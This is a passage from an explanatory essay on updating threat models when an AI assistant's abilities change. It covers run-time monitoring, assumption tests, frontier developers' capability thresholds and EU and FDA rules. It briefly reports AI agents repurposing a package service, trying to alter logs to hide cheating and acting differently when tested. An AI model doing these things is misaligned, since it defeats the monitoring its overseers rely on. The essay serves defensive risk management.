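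It is hard to say which line should change for the new checkpoint. In pytm's example, the properties of a language model include whether an outside company runs it, whether it processes personal data or untrusted input, and whether it has content filtering. In a discussion of a proposed change to the tool, volkthienpreecha (2026) mentions three more: whether the model can act as an agent, whether it has access to sensitive systems, and whether it executes code. These come closer to recording ability than anything in a plain STRIDE diagram. But each is either true or false and mostly describes what somebody has connected to the model, so the old and new checkpoints would have identical values.

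The team could put the version in the free-text description:

```
assistant.description = "Checkpoint of 1 August"
```

This line would change the report's wording but not its threats, because a rule cannot work out from a version's name what the model can do. In Threagile's workflow, the same edit would produce a new PDF listing the old risks. That may be worse than no re-run, because a reader would see a recent date and assume that somebody had considered the new model version. More often the version is stored in the product's settings or on the supplier's servers, so the threat model's file doesn't change and nothing triggers a re-run.

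pytm also has a check for staleness, which measures how many days lie between the threat model's file and the source code it describes. If the shop edits neither for six months, the gap stays the same and the check keeps passing, even if the supplier has replaced the model twice.

Both tools accept custom rules. A team could write one that reports a threat whenever the checkpoint in use differs from the last one the team tested, but the rule would need both values stored in the file and a way to fetch the current one automatically. pytm 1.4.1, from November 2026, has separate elements for a language model and an agent, so the checkpoint values could be stored on the model's own element. Tarandach, who maintains pytm, had asked volkthienpreecha in April whether the proposed threats belonged to the agent rather than the model.

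### Updating the threat model from the running system

Run-time threat modelling takes its information from the system in operation, whereas continuous threat modelling and threat models as code depend on a person to write something down. Yskout and colleagues made it the last of five maturity levels and placed current practice at the first, "Initial, ad-hoc". At the fourth level, an organisation would measure how closely its threat model still matches reality, though they did not know which measure would work. At the fifth, the running system would send observations to the threat model, such as an attempted attack or the amount of sensitive data in a store. These would trigger a reassessment, after which the system might automatically change a security setting or add a defence.

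Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ship in *Threat modeling at run time*. In port, smugglers might use the connection to the harbour's computers to find out which containers are on board. At sea that threat disappears, but somebody could send a false distress signal to lure the ship off course. The design-stage diagram includes all of these connections but cannot show which of them matter at a given moment. The crew might also install a wireless network that the designers did not know about.

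One proposal is to build the system model from three kinds of evidence: the design as recorded in code and specifications, the files that describe what runs on which machine, and logs of how the parts interact. An intrusion detector that finds an incident can trigger a reassessment of the whole system. A further stage, adaptive threat management, would let the system choose its own defences. A ship's system, for example, could use stronger encryption in port than at sea.

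The code tool would appear in such a model as soon as the assistant used it, even if no one had told the security team. This method also works for structural changes that agents make themselves. When OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board, no developer had a story to write or a file to edit, but the service's logs would have recorded sandboxes writing to it.

Logs can also reveal a competence change. Suppose the assistant has sent about one refund request per order for months, and in the week after an update it sends five for some orders. The arrows in the diagram are the same, but the frequency of requests has changed. Van Landuyt and colleagues include frequency in the information that logs contribute. The other methods so far could detect this change only if somebody at the shop knew about the new checkpoint.

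The drawback is that a new ability appears in the logs only after the assistant has used it, and by then the shop may have lost the money. Monitoring the logs would also miss the case of the customer whose relative learns of his illness, because the number of messages stays the same and only their content discloses the illness. Van Landuyt and colleagues' reasons for repeating the analysis include growth in attackers' capabilities, as when somebody publishes a new vulnerability, but not growth in the capabilities of a system's own components.

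Constant inspection slows a system down, so some researchers favour updating the threat model when particular events occur. Even then, it is difficult to keep the model current for a large system spread over many machines. A system that can lower its own defences also gives attackers a reason to manipulate the threat model. The team should make sure that an AI agent cannot write to the logs used to judge it, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter logs to hide their cheating.

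Parts of this existed before 2021. *Run-time risk management in adaptive ICT systems* describes SERSCIS, a project that combined design-stage threat models with monitoring data to detect and diagnose threats automatically, and tested this on an airport operations scenario. Airports, like ships, have a limited number of situations that an analyst can describe in advance, whereas nobody can list what a future model checkpoint will be able to do.

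### Tracking assumptions about ability

The remaining option is to write down the assumptions about ability and check them. To judge how likely a threat is, an analyst has to consider attackers' motives and skills, trust in outside parties and the strength of existing defences. Van Landuyt and colleagues observe that these considerations stay implicit in practice. Yskout and colleagues want software that records important assumptions during a session, so that someone can check later whether they hold.

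Planners and safety engineers have worked for longer on detecting when assumptions fail. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that the plan depends on and that could fail during its lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost (an observable sign that the assumption is failing), shaping actions to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions to limit the damage if it fails. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built on this in 2015 with assumption-based leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind a system's safety is weakening. She derives the assumptions from a hazard analysis of the system, and wants a plan for when to check each indicator and what to do if the assumption proves false.

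Neither method was designed for AI, but both fit a competence change well because they start from what the analysis relied on rather than from the diagram. Here is what one entry for the support assistant could look like, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Support assistant, with the identifier of the tested checkpoint |
| Assumed ability | If told only to get a customer as much money as possible, it cannot obtain refunds above the price paid |
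| What relies on this | The low rating of the refund flaw, and the decision to leave it unfixed |
| Test | 300 attempts on an isolated copy of the shop's systems, with the live assistant's prompts, tools and spending limit |
| Value that voids it | One success or more |
| When to test | Before any change to the model, prompts, tools or spending limit, and once a month in case the supplier has changed something |
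| Threats to reopen | Tampering with the refund service; overpayment to an angry customer without any attacker; denial of service through repeated requests |
| Until the review is finished | An employee approves any second refund on the same order |

In RAND's terms, the test is a signpost and the employee's approval is a hedging action. Keeping the assistant on the old checkpoint would be a shaping action. The shop could also repair the refund service so that it counts earlier refunds, and then delete the entry, which is better than testing the assumption indefinitely.

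The number of attempts follows from how rare a success the shop wants to detect. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, 50 attempts would reveal the ability only 39% of the time, and 300 attempts would reveal it 95% of the time. A rate of 1% is worth detecting because a fraudster can send as many e-mails as he likes. The strict limit also produces false alarms. If the shop had accepted an old checkpoint that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, an equally able successor would void the assumption in 26% of tests. Voiding the assumption only after three successes would reduce this to less than 1%, but a model with a 1% success rate would then pass 42% of the time. The shop has to decide which mistake is worse. Here the strict limit makes sense because a needless review of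 three threats takes little work.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success, because better prompts, more computation or a more convincing copy of the shop's systems might have changed the result. The team also has to confirm that the copy is isolated, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to do.

The entry covers the new checkpoint directly but the code tool only partly. The change of tools requires a new test, which may show that the assistant can now write a script to try hundreds of partial refunds. However, the test won't show that the code runner has an open connection to the internet, so the team still needs a diagram to identify that connection.

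pytm already has somewhere to put such an entry. Each element has a field for assumptions, and an assumption can exclude particular threats from the report. If a test voids the assumption, the team deletes it and the threats return at the next run. Without a test, though, the field is dangerous. "The assistant can't plan" might have been true when somebody typed it, and the exclusion would then silently apply to every later checkpoint.

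Assumption tracking also covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down. The threat of a relative learning of the customer's illness needs its own entry, as does every other threat the team dismissed because of the first model's limits. RAND's procedure discards assumptions that nothing depends on, so its list, unlike Microsoft's, may stay short enough to use.

### Letting a language model revise the threat model

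If a language model could write a good threat model cheaply, a team could repeat the whole analysis after every change and would hardly need to choose its triggers carefully.

Grofsky (2025) built a tool of this kind, AegisShield, for small organisations that lack security specialists. The user answers questions about the system, and the tool then sends a series of prompts to one of OpenAI's models to generate STRIDE threats, DREAD ratings, defences, test cases and an attack tree. The tool also fetches recent information about vulnerabilities and attacks from the public National Vulnerability Database and AlienVault's public Open Threat Exchange. In this respect it copes well with attackers who improve over time, since a later re-run would use newer information.

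Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats that the tool had generated with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies. He reports three results:

- The generated threats were significantly less complex, as measured by a readability score (*p* < 0.001).
- They were similar in meaning to the experts' threats (*p* < 0.05). He measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts.
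- The tool matched 85.4% of its threats to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attacks on computer systems.

These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they may seem. A short, readable threat can be wrong. The tool generated about 33 threats for each expert one, so many could resemble something an expert wrote while others were useless, and similarity alone does not show how many of the experts' threats the tool missed. An attack that matches the catalogue is a known type, but it may not be possible against this system. The threats without a match deserve a closer look because they may include the tool's mistakes as well as any new threats.

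Tarandach thinks language models are not good for threat modelling, because a model asked to analyse a system returns "regurgitated material" that links up at some point with a known issue, and may also invent threats. But he accepts that software can automate diagrams, easy findings and the handling of results, and he has built a chatbot that turns a prose description into a pytm file. According to GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the company's staff use an AI agent to create threat models, improve existing ones and check that they are ready for the security team. GitLab describes the agent as supporting human judgement, not replacing it.

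For the two test changes, such a tool is limited by what the user enters. It can easily add threats for the code tool once somebody mentions it. For the new checkpoint, only the version number in the system description changes. The language model behind the threat-modelling tool may well be older than the checkpoint and have no information about it, so any new threats in the output would come from the tool itself, as with ASTRIDE. If the team adds its test results to the description, the tool can use them and may save a good deal of writing.

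Frequent automatic output may also go unread. Suppose a tool lists 40 threats and the shop runs it after each of 20 code changes a week. Somebody would have 800 entries to read, which would take more than 13 hours at a minute each, and nearly all would repeat last week's. Grofsky's results concern the text of the threats, so they don't show whether a team would keep reading them. That seems unlikely, given that practitioners already find threat-modelling reports a lot of effort for little return.

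Threat models as code largely avoid this problem. The same file and the same rules produce the same threats, so the team can compare two reports and read only what differs. A language model may word the same threat differently each time, so a simple comparison would mark most of the list as new. A better approach would be to give the tool the existing threat model and ask for changes to particular entries, which is closer to how GitLab's staff use their agent to review existing threat models.

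### Choosing a trigger

Consider one invented year at the shop. On 1 February it adds the code tool. The supplier replaces the checkpoint on 1 May, 1 August and 1 November, and only the August checkpoint can find the refund flaw. The shop also edits its diagram five more times, to rename a process or tidy up the arrows, and none of these edits affects security. If each trigger led to a full re-run, the results would be:

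| Trigger | Re-runs | Needless | Code tool | August checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date: 31 December | 1 | 0 | Found after 11 months | Found after 5 months, if the team tests the model |
| Date: end of each quarter | 4 | 2 | Found after 2 months | Found after 2 months, if the team tests the model |
| Any edit to the diagram | 6 | 5 | Found at once | Missed |
| New model version | 3 | 2 | Missed | Found at once, if the supplier announces it and the team tests it |
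| Failed assumption test, run monthly | 1 | 0 | Missed, unless it changes a tested ability | Found within a month |
| Incident | Depends on luck | Few | Found after harm | Found after harm |

Edits to the diagram are the worst trigger for re-running this product's threat model. The shop would spend 414 hours on six re-runs, at the average of 69 hours each, and still miss the change that exposed it to fraud. The same rule would work much better for a product with a fixed model and frequent new tools.

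Unlike the other triggers, a scheduled date prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a change. But the date doesn't indicate where to look, and a team whose diagram hasn't changed may reuse its old answers, so the table's condition "if the team tests the model" is an important one.

The version trigger depends on the supplier to announce the change, and it misses new prompts and higher spending limits. It also fires on every announced update, trivial or important. The shop would do three full analyses to find one problem, and the ratio would be worse with monthly updates.

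An incident comes too late to help its victim, but other teams can use it as a trigger without their own customers being harmed. Anthropic did this when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own test runs. Incidents are also the only trigger in the table that can expose an assumption nobody had thought of.

Any of these triggers is useless if the person who sees it is free to dismiss it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let ExploitGym continue after the alarm. The last rows of the worked entry guard against this by listing in advance which threats to reopen and what to restrict in the meantime.

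A small task for each trigger would suit the shop better than a full re-run. When the diagram changes, an analyst reviews only the changed elements, which means 12 new cells for the code tool and a few minutes for each cosmetic edit. Software can run the assumption tests for each new version and on the first of each month. If a test fails, an analyst reopens the threats named in the entry. After an incident at the shop or elsewhere, the team adds an entry if the existing ones would not have caught it. Over the invented year, this amounts to one review of 12 cells, five quick checks, some automated testing and one review of three threats in August. The yearly review can then concentrate on finding what else the team has been assuming the assistant cannot do, since none of the automatic triggers can reveal this.

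## Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks and in law

A STRIDE analyst starts from a diagram of the system and works towards the possible harm. The companies that train the most advanced AI models have adopted safety frameworks that reverse this order. They start with a harm, such as a biological attack, and work out what abilities a model would need to contribute to it. They then test their models for those abilities, and reassess the risk or add safeguards when they find them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which they must act.

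Developers' frameworks record the kind of estimate that a STRIDE table leaves out. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### From a harm to an ability

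Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. For each, it defines a Critical Capability Level, the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to harm in that way. "Early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to that level. The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below it, because a model might otherwise pass the critical level between two assessments. A model that reaches the alert threshold needs a response plan, which usually means tighter security around its weights and stricter limits on what users can get from it.

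Google DeepMind has such levels for four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in two of these areas, which cover harm that is significant but not severe.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. DREAD scores also reflect how skilled an attacker has to be, but Anthropic's criteria depend on how much of that skill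 the model supplies.

The shop's written assumption about its refund flaw, with its test and the steps that follow, is a small threshold of the same type.

### What prompts a new assessment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The three frameworks differ in what makes a developer look again:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
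|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an assessment | The calendar (every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | The first outside release of a new frontier model | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not yet covered by safeguards |
| Changes after release | Enter the next regular report | Count if they could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Count if the gain is unexpectedly large, or if new features make the old assessment inapplicable |
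| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal "governance function" | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |

Google DeepMind has the most detailed procedure for new checkpoints. After each further round of training, it checks whether the checkpoint has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better than the last one it fully assessed. This check uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may include quick versions of the early warning evaluations. Only a checkpoint with a large enough gain needs the full assessment. The company treats checkpoints from the same original training run as one model, but still tests the new ones. A product team could also use a quick test to decide whether to run a full one.

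Under OpenAI's rules, structural changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model or adding significant new features can also reopen an assessment. The Decoder reports that new data can too, which would cover an ability that users discover after release.

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Its Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on a stated date, so a change to a released model should enter the analysis within about six months. Anthropic analyses an updated checkpoint sooner only if it judges the checkpoint significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

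### Anthropic's earlier triggers

Until 2026, Anthropic tied its assessments to effective compute as well as to time. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The 2023 version of its framework required new tests when effective compute had increased fourfold, or when three months of improvements made after the original training had accumulated.

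The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of a dangerous ability. Since the next tests were due after a factor of four, a model that had just passed would still have a margin of

6 / 4 = 1.5

when Anthropic tested again. However, Anthropic (2026) records that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to provide this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

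The three-month interval also proved too short. In October 2024 Anthropic said it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months because frequent deadlines had pushed teams to run tests instead of improving them. Yskout and colleagues' figures for full re-runs suggest that a product team, with fewer people, would have the same problem sooner.

A fixed reporting interval allows more change when progress speeds up. In an illustration from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. The policy's current version has no trigger based on computation, so if progress doubled in speed, Anthropic would have to notice and report more often than the six-month limit requires.

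### Who decides

All three companies leave it to their own people to decide whether a model they want to release is safe enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The independent critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph and names no person or committee.

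Competitors' behaviour can also affect which safeguards a model gets. Google DeepMind may count the risk of a release as low if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Two equally capable models could therefore have different safeguards because one came out later.

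Anthropic has gone furthest in inviting outside review. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review. A review is required only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

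### OpenAI's cyber rating, from High to Critical

In its framework, OpenAI calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards to be in place before OpenAI releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

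On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a launch as High capability in cybersecurity. It applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller use of the model once they verify their identity, and it used an older model to handle requests that seemed risky.

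Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

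On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, initially to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Crossing the highest threshold therefore limited who could use those capabilities but did not prevent the model's release.

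The case shows what a threshold adds to a threat model. OpenAI changed its rating because a model had become more capable. It acted in February and August because it could not rule out the ability. The shop's analysts, by contrast, dismissed the refund fraud.

OpenAI had prepared its response to the new rating less well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would handle Critical capabilities, and that its promise of safeguards meant little without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI had 25 days between its warning about Astra and the final rating. The release safeguards would also have been little help against the summer's break-ins, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after the intrusion into Hugging Face.

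### Tests that may miss the ability

A threshold works only if the developer's tests bring out what the model can do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as telling the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Measurements by Davidson and colleagues suggest that such techniques can greatly improve performance on some tasks.

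Newer models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its analysis, along with the possibility that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

Developers reply that they leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the scaffolds and computation needed to match the systems people will probably build with them. It can test more often if progress makes the margin too small, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

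In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible response to an inconclusive result. The shop could likewise have an employee approve second refunds when its test of a new checkpoint is inconclusive.

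### Thresholds that their authors rewrite

Developers can also change the thresholds. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it handles the problem through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, because a problem that partly needs a response from society can still need one from OpenAI. Google DeepMind kept a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory.

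Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it can be to judge a rewritten threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it by observing or expecting AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this meant double the progress, not double researchers' productivity. Under a further change that took effect on 8 July, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate constant.

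This narrowed the definition shortly before outsiders began to ask whether Anthropic had met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers had some disagreements about this, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could publish.

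Five days after the review, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. According to its filing with the US financial regulator, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

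The July change therefore did not stop Anthropic from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement but found this hard to define in a workable way. Even so, anyone comparing two of its reports has to check whether the models, the definition, or both have changed.

Critics object more strongly to changes in what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes the loss of unilateral commitments to slow down or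 stop.

Anthropic replies that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, though it says the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors act.

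Anthropic has since postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher security and safety standards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also called for laws that would require risk assessments before training and let regulators block releases, so that companies like his own would no longer make such decisions alone.

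### Duties to update under EU law

European law requires developers to keep some assessments current. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

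Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the severe risks of a model are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this justification. The code's examples include both kinds of change that matter for a STRIDE analysis:

- further training that materially changes the model's capabilities
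- access to additional tools
- more computation each time the model runs
- a major change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Google DeepMind's test for new checkpoints closely matches the code's: whether a gain could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk.

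Developers still write most of the details, including the levels of risk they consider acceptable. Legal duties can also lead developers to produce separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act, while the company still uses its own *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to check that a system meets the legal requirements before selling it, and to repeat the check after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original check and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

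The rule could cover a competence change. If a new checkpoint ranked applicants in a way that human reviewers could no longer understand or correct, the system might stop meeting the requirement for human oversight, even though its diagram and purpose had not changed. But the provider would have to test the checkpoint to find out. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The shop's support assistant would probably not be high-risk.

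### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to medical software in advance, so that the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each one. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes if it follows the agreed procedure. Any other change that would normally need a new submission still needs one.

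Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not cover extending the software to look for tumours.

The shop could write a similar plan for its assistant. It might accept any new checkpoint that answers customers' questions at least as well as the old one, fails all 300 attempts at the refund fraud, and never reveals an illness in a set of test conversations. It would review any other checkpoint before using it. The stroke software's target is a minimum, because manufacturers of medical software mainly have to show that a change has not made it worse. The shop also has to show that its assistant has not become too good at something, so its refund test sets a maximum.

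Advance approval suits software with a narrow task better than a general-purpose model, because the manufacturer of narrow software can list the changes it expects. A plan for those changes is also useless if the supplier switches the model before anyone has run the tests.

### Safety cases that respond to monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and may update the case in response to monitoring after release. In most industries, people write a safety case before release and rarely revise it, partly because revising it by hand takes a lot of work.

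*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that helps a developer keep its safety case current. The software combines two techniques associated with self-driving vehicles. Checkable safety arguments link each claim to information about the system, and the software flags any claim that no longer matches that information. Safety performance indicators are measurements with limits, and a claim loses its support when a measurement passes its limit. People then revise the safety case.

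For the shop, the main claim might be that the assistant can safely request refunds without an employee's approval. Three claims could support it, with invented limits:

| Supporting claim | What the software checks | The claim loses its support if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot carry out the refund fraud | The checkpoint in use | It differs from the one the shop tested |
| The assistant requests refunds normally | Average refund requests per order each week | The average exceeds 1.2 |
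| The daily ceiling limits the loss | The setting in the refund service | It is above £2,000 |

A new checkpoint would leave the first claim unsupported, and the software would show that the main claim depends on it. In Yskout and colleagues' projects, teams often had to start again, partly because nobody had recorded such links.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities, so it has not been shown to catch a dangerous change in a real product. They also stress that the original argument has to be correct. If the shop never made a claim about customers' illnesses, the software would have nothing to check when the assistant began revealing them.

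### What the thresholds leave to the product team

Even a perfect framework would not have revealed the shop's refund flaw, because the frameworks cover only a few severe harms. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model can stay below every threshold and still find the refund flaw. Anthropic says it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society, and Google DeepMind says its framework complements its other safety practices.

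The shop can still use a published rating as a reason to review its own diagram. If it moves its assistant from a model rated High in cybersecurity to one rated Critical, it should test its container and no longer assume that it will hold the assistant. It might also remove the code tool or cut its internet connection. OpenAI cannot make these decisions, because it does not know what the shop has connected to the model.

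The AI Act helps somewhat by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A company that fine-tunes a model does not usually take over the developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. But the documentation is written for thousands of customers, so the shop can learn from it only what the model does in general.

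A rating can also stay the same while the product changes. OpenAI plans to give more users access to Astra with less restrictive cyber safeguards. If it did this for the shop's account, the assistant could do more than before, even though its checkpoint, tools and Critical rating had not changed. The shop would therefore need to repeat its own tests when the supplier's safeguards change.
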